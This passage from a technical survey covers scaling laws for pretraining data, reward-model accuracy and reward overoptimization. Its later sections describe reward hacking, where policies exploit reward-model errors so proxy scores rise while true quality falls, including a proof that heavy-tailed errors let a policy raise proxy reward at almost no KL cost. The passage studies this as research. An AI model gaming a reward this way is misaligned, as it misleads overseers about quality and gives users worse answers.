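Here the data exponent is slightly larger than the size exponent. Putting each set of constants into the equations for the best split, at the 5.9 × 10^23 operations that Chinchilla used by the 6ND estimate, gives:

| Constants | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
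| DeepMind, before rounding | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The refit recommends nearly the same split between model size and data that DeepMind used for Chinchilla, and it agrees with the paper's other two methods, so the correction strengthens the paper's practical advice. It also reduces Chinchilla's predicted gain over Gopher from about 0.06 to 0.03 nats.

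Rounding explains part of the original error. Printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest arose because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed this.

The same fault made the error bars far too narrow. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size, and the corrected range is about 50 times wider. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the original precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had fewer than 500. When researchers estimate uncertainty by refitting resampled data, a program that stops early barely moves from its starting point each time, so the estimates agree closely even if the data leave the exponent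 uncertain.

Even the corrected fit is much better for forecasting loss than for choosing a model's size. For budgets of 10^26 operations or more, it is consistent with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. As Kaplan and colleagues had found, however, loss rises only slightly when a model is somewhat larger or smaller than the best size. With the refitted constants, a model twice or half the best size for Chinchilla's compute has a loss only 0.005 nats higher, which about 19% more compute would offset.

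Two papers from 2026 question the form of the DeepMind formula, which adds the loss from limited model size to the loss from limited data as if neither affected the other. Kaplan and colleagues' formula let the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines both approaches. On the Farseer collection of training runs, its formula's errors were about a third of the DeepMind formula's when extrapolating to larger models and less than half when extrapolating to more data. On the farthest extrapolations, the two formulas' errors were nearly equal.

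The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also depends on how much text each token holds. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) varied this amount and found that the best model size is proportional to the data measured in bytes, not tokens. If 20 tokens per parameter is right for a tokenizer with 4-byte tokens, about 10 would be right for one with 8-byte tokens.

### The value of repeated text

Training on much more data uses up the supply of text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that, based on DeepMind's results, the 530-billion-parameter model MT-NLG should have been trained on 11 trillion tokens instead of 270 billion. They studied how much a model gains from training on the same text again. A full pass over the training text is called an epoch, and most large models of the time were trained for only one. The team trained about 400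 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for hundreds of epochs.

They kept DeepMind's formula but replaced the token count D with an effective count:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Each repetition is worth about 6% less than the one before. The formula gives these values:

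| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 14.9 × U |
| Unlimited | 16 × U |

Training on the same text up to four times is therefore nearly as good as training on new text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters had a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. The team used a similar formula for excess parameters, and concluded that developers short of data should increase the number of passes slightly faster than the number of parameters as they add compute.

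This applies to repeating the whole dataset. Repeating a small part of it many times can be harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made the model significantly worse.

### When repetition does harm

The effective count D′ can only rise with more passes, so the formula cannot predict that repetition will raise the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some runs, where the models had overfitted, memorizing the training text at the expense of predicting new text. The formula badly underestimated the loss of those runs. The team expected that better training settings could prevent overfitting and left it out of the formula.

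Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put it back in. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 epochs. Their simplest formula counts repeated tokens at full value and adds a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1+R))^β + P·R·N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with model size relative to the amount of unique text. P is the only new constant. A version with three more constants, in which each repetition does more harm than the last, fits better. At high compute, this version favors larger models and fewer passes, contrary to the 2023 advice.

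To test the formulas, the researchers trained the model that each one recommends. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, they got these results:

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

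The new formula also did best in the two other settings tested. This is stronger evidence than a close fit, particularly because the winning model was more than twice the size of any in the main set of runs. The model is still small, though, and this test doesn't show whether the advice holds at a thousand times the compute.

The harm from repetition depends heavily on training settings. Weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero during training, limits memorization. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times its usual strength cut the penalty by about 70%. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, went further and asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay up to about 30 times the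 usual strength, the loss fell steadily with size:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions of parameters

The floor of 3.43 is the lowest loss this method can reach with this much text, not the irreducible loss of language. The researchers lowered the floor to 3.27 by averaging the predictions of many separately trained models. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result of using both larger models and more of them. These floors are extrapolations, and the equation above has three adjustable numbers fitted to only four model sizes. Repeating the runs with different random starting points moved the floors by no more than 0.02, but that checks only for noise, not whether the curve has the right shape.

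The data behind such laws are also limited. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes Muennighoff and colleagues' results as the only public set covering many model sizes and repeated passes over the data. Of its 232 combinations, 214 have only one run. In three of the other 18, the losses differed between runs by 0.17 to 0.36 nats, about as much as the typical error of the best formulas on held-out runs. Some of the differences in accuracy between formulas may therefore be due to noise.

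### Better text, code and synthetic text

Developers short of text can also change what they train on. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower scores on language tasks. They estimate that doubling a dataset with code and training on it for four passes is about as good as having eight times as much unique data. Keeping only the quarter of the text that another language model predicted best, and training on it twice, improved scores, but removing duplicated passages did not.

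Researchers disagree about whether better text changes the split between model size and data. DeepSeek found that cleaner data favors larger models with fewer tokens per parameter, and reported a size exponent of 0.58 on one web dataset. Porian and colleagues measured 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the data. Hoffmann and colleagues had found only a small difference between web text (0.50) and code (0.53).

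Synthetic text, which a model writes or rewrites, is another substitute. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reviews work in which rephrased web pages replaced repeated ones, and work in which good text in one language partly made up for a shortage in another. Training a model to imitate another of the same size also helped. Kim and colleagues did this with 300-million-parameter models, and the new model reached a lower loss than the existing one. A single model of that size trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage. These results are for particular methods and give no general exchange rate between synthetic and fresh text like the one R* gives for repetition.

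### Why developers train past the optimum

Many developers now deliberately use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 at roughly 1,900. The compute-optimal split minimizes the cost of training alone, and a popular model may process far more text in use than it ever did in training. Each token in use takes about 2N operations, so the total over the model's life is

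6ND + 2NT

where T is the number of tokens processed in use. A smaller N reduces both terms, which can justify a larger D.

According to the refitted constants, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would reach Chinchilla's predicted loss after training on 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training it would take 30% more compute, but using it would take half as much per token, so it would take less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens in use. More data doesn't reduce the loss caused by limited size, so with the same constants, no amount of text would bring a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters to that loss. Better data or training methods would change the constants.

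According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), Sardana and colleagues showed that smaller models trained for longer are a better choice when a model will be used heavily, and Gadre and colleagues showed that scaling laws still predict the loss of models trained well past the optimum. Developers can therefore forecast the loss of a small model trained on a lot of text and choose its size based on how much they expect people to use it.

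## 2020 to 2025: how well models learn human preferences from more labels

Human judgments are much scarcer than text. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the roughly 65,000 comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used in 2020, so it matters how much a reward model improves with each new batch. Researchers usually measure this by accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. Guessing gives 50%. Researchers can measure accuracy with little compute before they train any policy, so it gives an early sign of whether more feedback will help.

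### Gains per doubling on summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the parameters raised it by about 1.8. Going from the fewest comparisons to the most therefore added about 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest added about 11. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single person.

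A fixed gain per doubling of data is a log-linear law. The evidence for this one covers only three doublings, compared with about seven for Kaplan and colleagues' data law for text.

### Graded quality and right answers

Comparisons help more on some tasks than on others. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested when learning from comparisons works better than imitating good answers, using models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as choosing the better summary or the most sensible continuation of a scene, comparisons gave much higher accuracy, and the advantage often grew with model size. The two methods did about equally well at every size on tasks with only right and wrong answers, such as whether code passes its tests. The models had already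 seen a great deal of Python code, which made imitation unusually hard to beat on the code task.

The team also tried to reduce the number of human labels needed. Before training the models on a small set of human comparisons, they trained them on millions of pairs drawn from StackExchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits reverted as vandalism. This raised accuracy after both 500 and 5,000 human comparisons, and it helped larger models more. How accuracy improves with more human labels therefore depends on what the model learned beforehand.

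### A formula for accuracy

The same company produced the first explicit formula for both resources. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had paid crowdworkers hold conversations with a chatbot and pick the better of two replies at each turn. Their main dataset has about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the helpfulness data alone, they fitted

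accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10^11) + 0.015·log(D/(8·10^4))

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. At 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 72%.

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, and the gains depend on it:

| Change | Gain with natural logarithms | Gain with base-10 logarithms |
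| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice the parameters | 0.49 points | 0.21 points |
| Twice the comparisons | 1.04 points | 0.45 points |

The formula probably uses natural logarithms. Askell and colleagues, largely the same team, write "log" for the natural logarithm in their loss formula. Natural logarithms would also give a gain of 1.04 points per doubling of data, close to Stiennon and colleagues' 1.1. If so, a 100-billion-parameter reward model would need about 17 million comparisons to reach 80%, roughly 200 times as many as the formula's reference point.

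The ratio between the gain from more comparisons and the gain from more parameters is the same in either logarithm base. Although the two studies used similar networks, Bai and colleagues' formula favors spending additional money on labels, while Stiennon and colleagues' figures favor spending it on a larger model. In Bai and colleagues' formula, one doubling of the comparisons gives the same gain as 2.1 doublings of the parameters. In Stiennon and colleagues' figures, one doubling of the parameters gives the same gain as 1.6 doublings of the comparisons.

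The formula also fails on other data. Trends were less regular when Bai and colleagues mixed the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When they trained reward models on Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, the models' behavior changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and they found no simple formula to predict this change. They suggest that it may be related to the summaries having been written by a model with 6 billion parameters. The figure of 1.8 points per doubling of parameters comes from the same comparisons and covers model sizes on both sides of the change, so it may average over a sudden jump rather than describe a steady gain.

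### The kind of label and the number of labels

Meta collected far more comparisons for its chatbot. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that larger reward models were more accurate for a similar amount of data, and that accuracy had not leveled off with the data collected by then. Meta measured this trend on its own weekly batches, so the better-supported figure for the amount of data is about 1.4 million comparisons. Later papers sometimes give 2.9 million, the total in Meta's data table, which includes about 1.5 million from public datasets. Each time Meta improved the chatbot, annotators compared answers from the newer version, so the trend combines the effect of more labels with the effect of newer ones.

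Adding labels of the wrong kind may not improve a reward model. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset rose as the training data grew, by 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling for SafeRLHF, the most responsive dataset. On RewardBench, a separate set of tests of chat, reasoning and safety, more data often did not help and sometimes lowered the score. In one case, a model trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 from Bai and colleagues' dataset.

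That result probably refers to the safety tests, where SafeRLHF did best at every size. Bai and colleagues' data did best on reasoning, and a third dataset, UltraFeedback, on chat. The result therefore shows that data relevant to the test helps more, but not that one dataset is 14 times as good as another in general. Shen and colleagues also found that larger models gained less from each doubling of data. Bai and colleagues' formula can't express this, because it gives the same gain per doubling for every model size.

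Results from 2026 are similar. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reward models for images and captions that learn from automatically altered examples instead of human labels. Changing the number of examples or the length of training moved benchmark accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while the choice of pairs determined which reward the model learned. Only a small final layer was trainable, which may be why extra data helped so little. Richer labels can help even when the number of comparisons stays the same. In *EnGRICH* (2026), the reward model's benchmark scores improved steadily as the number of comparisons with written human critiques rose from zero to 12,000, out of a fixed total of 60,000.

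### Fifteen million forum votes

Researchers need more comparisons than annotators can supply if they want to measure a scaling law over a wide range. One solution is to have another network label the comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this, using 600 to 300,000 synthetic comparisons to study policies optimized against a reward model. Another solution is to collect preferences that people have already expressed online.

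Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took the second route at Alibaba. They paired answers to the same StackExchange question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave about 15 million comparisons. In a preliminary test with 800,000 pairs from each source, a model trained on StackExchange reached 76.7% on one benchmark and a model trained on Reddit reached 59.5%, another large difference at equal quantity. The team then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, showing them each comparison once, and tracked the loss on 12 outside test sets. The trends depended on what the test measured:

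| Type of test | Example | Trend as training data grew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | spotting a well-written answer with a planted error | loss fell as a power law at all three sizes |
| Objective | telling a correct mathematical solution from an incorrect one | no improvement at 1.5 billion parameters, mixed at 7 billion, consistent improvement at 72 billion |
| Subjective | predicting which chatbot answer a user preferred | loss leveled off early or rose |

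The objective results show that it is risky to predict a large model's performance from a small one's. On difficult science questions and one set of coding problems, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse with more data, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains the results on the subjective tests. Some of these tests reward length and formatting, and a model that stops favoring them loses points. Early in training, the model relied heavily on length. It was right 82% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. More training improved its accuracy when people had preferred the shorter answer and left the other figure about the same, so the model came to depend less on length. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model also had a problem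 with length in 2020. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, human judges preferred the edit 76% of the time, but the reward model scored the edit higher only 63% of the time.

Style accounts for part of the result. When the researchers held length and formatting constant, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still brought no improvement. They leave the rest unexplained, but overconfidence is not the cause, because they rescaled each model's scores to fit the test set before computing the loss for this comparison.

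Training on forum votes first still helped. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one adversarial test by 7.7 points when the team then trained the model on 7,000 human comparisons, and by 2.3 points when they used a different set of 800,000. Model size also had a modest effect on subjective accuracy after training on human comparisons. Without training on forum votes, the 72-billion-parameter models were 1.4 to 2.0 points better than the 7-billion-parameter ones at predicting chatbot users' choices, or about half a point per doubling of parameters. This is close to Bai and colleagues' figure with natural logarithms.

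Ordinary conversations are another potential source of feedback. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models trained on users' reactions to a chatbot, without any annotated pairs, matched conventional ones. The 8-billion-parameter version did better than the 4-billion-parameter one, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a scaling curve.

### A power law for telling models apart

The reward-model result that most resembles a pretraining law comes from a task with no human labels at all. In 2025, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, introduced a method called POLAR. They collected answers from many language models and trained a network to recognize which answers came from the same one. Each training example has two answers from model A and one from model B, all to the same prompt. The loss is

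−log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁))

where r(A₁, A₂) is the score for A's second answer when A's first serves as the reference. This is the usual loss for comparisons, but the label is simply a record of which model wrote what, so researchers can produce as many examples as they can afford to generate. In a second stage, people rank three answers to a prompt, and the network learns to give higher scores to the answers they ranked higher.

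For the first stage, the team trained five networks with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted

L = 0.9·N^(−0.0425) and L = 2.4·C^(−0.0342)

Increasing parameters tenfold lowers the loss by about 9%, and increasing compute tenfold lowers it by about 8%. Both reductions are smaller than those Kaplan and colleagues found for text. The curves fit closely, with R² of about 0.99, but they were fitted to five networks that had already been trained, and were not used to forecast the loss of another. They also approach zero loss, although some loss must be unavoidable because two models sometimes give indistinguishable answers.

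This loss measures how well the network tells models apart, and a lower value doesn't necessarily mean better predictions of human preferences. The finished reward models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, performed about equally well on human preference tests, even though one was nearly four times the size of the other. On science and engineering questions they scored roughly 80% and 81%, while the best competing reward model scored 55%.

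### How disagreement limits accuracy

Even a perfect reward model would get some held-out comparisons wrong, because people disagree. Such a model would always pick the answer that most annotators would pick, so its accuracy would be the chance that a single annotator's label matches that majority. This limit can be higher than the 73% agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers.

Suppose first that every comparison is equally contentious, and each annotator sides with the majority with probability q. Two annotators agree when both side with the majority or both go against it, so

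q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

which gives q = 0.84 and a limit of 84%. Now suppose instead that 54% of the comparisons are coin tosses and everyone agrees on the rest. Two annotators again agree 73% of the time, but the limit is only 73%. Any other mixture falls between the two. The loss has a floor for the same reason. In the first case it is 0.44 nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so less than half of the initial loss is removable.

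Neither Stiennon and colleagues' figures nor Bai and colleagues' formula includes such a limit, so both will overestimate the gains as accuracy approaches it. A plateau is also hard to interpret without knowing the limit, since the model may have learned nearly everything it can from the labels.

Meta's data show how much depends on the mix of easy and hard comparisons. Annotators there also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen answer. The table gives the accuracy of Meta's two reward models, each on its own kind of data:

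| Strength of the annotator's preference | Helpfulness | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

A test set with more near ties would lower overall accuracy even if the reward model stayed the same. The same helpfulness model scored 80.0% on a public set of Reddit comparisons, so accuracies from different datasets can't go on one curve.

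Near ties may also become more common as chatbots improve. Bai and colleagues found that reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both answers had high scores. Human judges have the same difficulty. When Askell and colleagues had contractors compare chatbots of different sizes, the ratings rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. They doubted that the two largest models were equally good, and attributed the similar ratings to the contractors' limited training and incentive to finish quickly. If annotators can't see an improvement, collecting more of their labels won't train a reward model to detect it.

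Random label errors weaken an apparent preference but don't reverse it unless more than half the labels are flipped. If people prefer an answer with probability p and a share f of the labels are flipped at random, the apparent preference becomes f + p(1 − 2f). A preference of 0.90 with 30% of the labels flipped becomes 0.66. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained with 30% flipped labels kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lower figure can mean accuracy only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. If the best accuracy was 70%, for example, keeping 79% of it leaves about 55%. The models' scores also moved closer together, which accuracy doesn't measure.

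Knowing where annotators disagree can reduce the number of labels needed. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement among annotators as a sign of how strong each preference is. On one public dataset, the method matched the benchmark score of standard training with about 30% fewer comparisons.

### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

Developers care about accuracy because they expect a more accurate reward model to train a better policy. Askell and colleagues expected the two to improve roughly in proportion, and the Llama 2 team wrote that, other things being equal, an improvement in the reward model carries over directly to the chatbot. In several experiments, however, accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted policy quality poorly. The comparisons use a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training soon writes different ones, including answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

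For example, accuracy understated the differences in how well POLAR reward models trained policies. The 1.8- and 7-billion-parameter versions were about equally accurate, but the larger one produced better policies from all four starting models that Dou and colleagues tried. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 52.7 with the smaller reward model and to 56.3 with the larger. For the other three, the larger reward model led by 0.5 to 2 points. A reward model made without the first stage of training also did well on preference tests, but the policies trained with it scored 2 to 3 points lower.

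Reward models that agree more often with reference preferences can also produce worse policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing. Each judge was a language model that read two stories and picked the better one, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes, provided the reference verdicts. At every size, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the reference more often. The judges were then used to train policies. The policy wrote two stories, the judge picked one, and training made stories like it more likely. In seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak quality, according to the same reference model.

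Training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The policy trained with the more accurate judge climbed to an Elo rating of 803, based on wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons, and then fell to 501 by the end of the run. The policy trained with the original judge finished at 542. The more accurate judge was better for a short run but worse for the full one.

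Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the result. The reference was also a model rather than a person, and a smaller follow-up with another model as the reference was inconclusive. But even a partial reversal is a problem for forecasting. A formula such as Bai and colleagues' can predict how accurate the next reward model will be, but a developer would still have to train a policy with that reward model to find out whether the extra labels were worth buying.

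## 2022 onward: the law of optimizing an imperfect reward

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to measure overoptimization, in which a policy's reward model scores keep rising while its answers get worse. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Summaries improved when policies moved a moderate distance from the starting point but got worse for those that moved furthest, where people tended to dislike what the reward model scored highly.

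A developer who could predict this turning point would know how far to train and how good the result would be. Gao and colleagues found formulas for both in 2022, in experiments that used a neural network in place of people.

### A network in place of the labelers

Human labels were too expensive for these experiments. Each curve tracks true quality at many points, and neighboring points differ only slightly. For a single point, measuring how often people prefer one policy to another with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 judgments.

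Gao and colleagues therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, built earlier for OpenAI's InstructGPT, to define what counts as a good answer. Its score is the gold reward. A policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the team always labeled the answer with the higher gold reward "preferred". They kept 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The scores of these models are the proxy rewards. The team then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold reward throughout.

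They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold reward so that one unit is one standard deviation.

### Reward as a function of distance

The formulas use d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root makes sense because small improvements are proportional to it. Suppose a policy picks between two answers with equal probability. Raising the better answer's probability to 0.55 uses 0.005 nats of KL divergence, and raising it to 0.60 uses 0.020 nats, so twice the improvement takes four times the divergence. Earlier in 2022, Bai and colleagues had observed that the reward model's score grows roughly in proportion to √KL during training.

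Gao and colleagues saw roughly the same for the proxy reward at larger distances. The gold reward, R, falls behind it:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The α term is the gain from optimization, and the β term is the damage, which grows faster. This β is a fitted coefficient and is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Both coefficients depend on the method and the reward model. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse.

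### Where the gold reward peaks

For best-of-n, R = αd − βd². The derivative, α − 2βd, is zero at

d = α/(2β)

where the gold reward is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started.

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25 nats. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.

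| Answers sampled, n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

If a better reward model halves β to 0.1, the peak reward doubles to 2.5, but reaching it takes about 200 billion answers per prompt. Nobody would sample that many, so with a good enough reward model, best-of-n would not show overoptimization in practice.

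For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β·log d − β, which is zero at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

where the gold reward is βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = e², or 7.39. That is 55 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.48. The policy falls back to its starting quality at d = e³, about 400 nats.

Because α/β is in an exponent, small errors in it move the predicted peak a lot. If β is really 0.22, the peak is at 32 nats instead of 55. A developer who trains to 55 nats anyway still gets a gold reward of 1.18, close to the best possible 1.24, because the curve is flat near its top. But the forecast was 1.48, which is 25% too high. The formula is therefore more reliable for deciding when to stop training than for predicting how good the policy will be.

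### How far the predictions reached

The best evidence for the law is the advance prediction for best-of-n, which extrapolated from 1,000 answers per prompt to 60,000. This is a short extrapolation in the formula's own variable, d, which rises only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30%. For reinforcement learning, the team fitted the early part of each curve and compared it with the rest. This is a weaker test, because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

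They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is awkward because a developer normally sees only the proxy.

The law also describes averages over many prompts, so a single prompt may not follow it. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy reward was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold reward rose again to 0.55.

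### What moves the peak

Reward model size has the most regular effect. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for every size, and β fell as the reward model grew. Researchers can therefore estimate the peak for a larger reward model from fits to a few smaller ones.

More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β changed less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655. In pretraining, by contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues found four passes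 over a text nearly as good as fresh text.

Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Comparing only two sizes provides thin evidence, however. In 2026, Raychev and colleagues saw a different pattern with judges that reasoned before choosing between two stories. Their policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130, the one with 4 billion around step 320, and two smaller ones near the end of a run of about 460 steps. The results could still be compatible because training steps and distance are different measures, but a developer who plans by training time should expect a larger policy to peak sooner.

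The KL penalty brought no measurable benefit. It raised the proxy reward at a given distance, but the gold reward depended only on the distance, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. A penalty can also stop a policy from improving too soon. Using a judge that answered immediately, Raychev and colleagues weakened their penalty fiftyfold, and the policy's peak rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100 Elo.

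### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues connect the two terms of their formulas to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed around zero, the gold reward with variance 1 and the noise with variance 0.25. An answer with a proxy reward of 2 then has an expected gold reward of 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25), or 1.6. Optimization partly selects answers whose noise happens to be high, which makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy reward. But this effect can never make the expected gold reward fall, because it always rises with the proxy reward.

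They attribute the fall, and so most of the β term, to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained only on comparisons in which the longer answer was better may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping.

The effect of optimizing a proxy reward also depends on how often the reward contains very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, and light-tailed otherwise, as in a normal distribution. The paper proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy.

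Suppose the proxy reward's errors exceed t with probability 1/t², a heavy tail. A policy that gives an answer with an error of a million once in every 100,000 answers raises its average proxy reward by 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, and its true quality hardly changes because nearly all its answers are the same as before. If the probability is instead e^(−t), a light tail, raising the average by the same amount this way takes about 10 nats. A KL penalty therefore blocks this strategy when the tail is light but does almost nothing to prevent it when the tail is heavy.

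Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues' formula instead has quality peak and then fall indefinitely, so if it holds at large distances, at least one of these assumptions must fail in their experiments. Independence is the most likely to fail, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice.

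They looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. Scores for 16,000 chatbot answers looked approximately normal, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13 nats. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to limit current reward models, at least not these two, but future rewards aren't guaranteed to be light-tailed.

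*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four shapes that the true-reward curve can take in theory under methods such as best-of-n: it may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. With positive α and β, Gao and colleagues' formulas allow only a rise followed by a fall.

### The same curve without a reward model

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. DPO uses the same loss as reward models but scores an answer as β·log(π/π_start), where β here is the strength of the KL penalty. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

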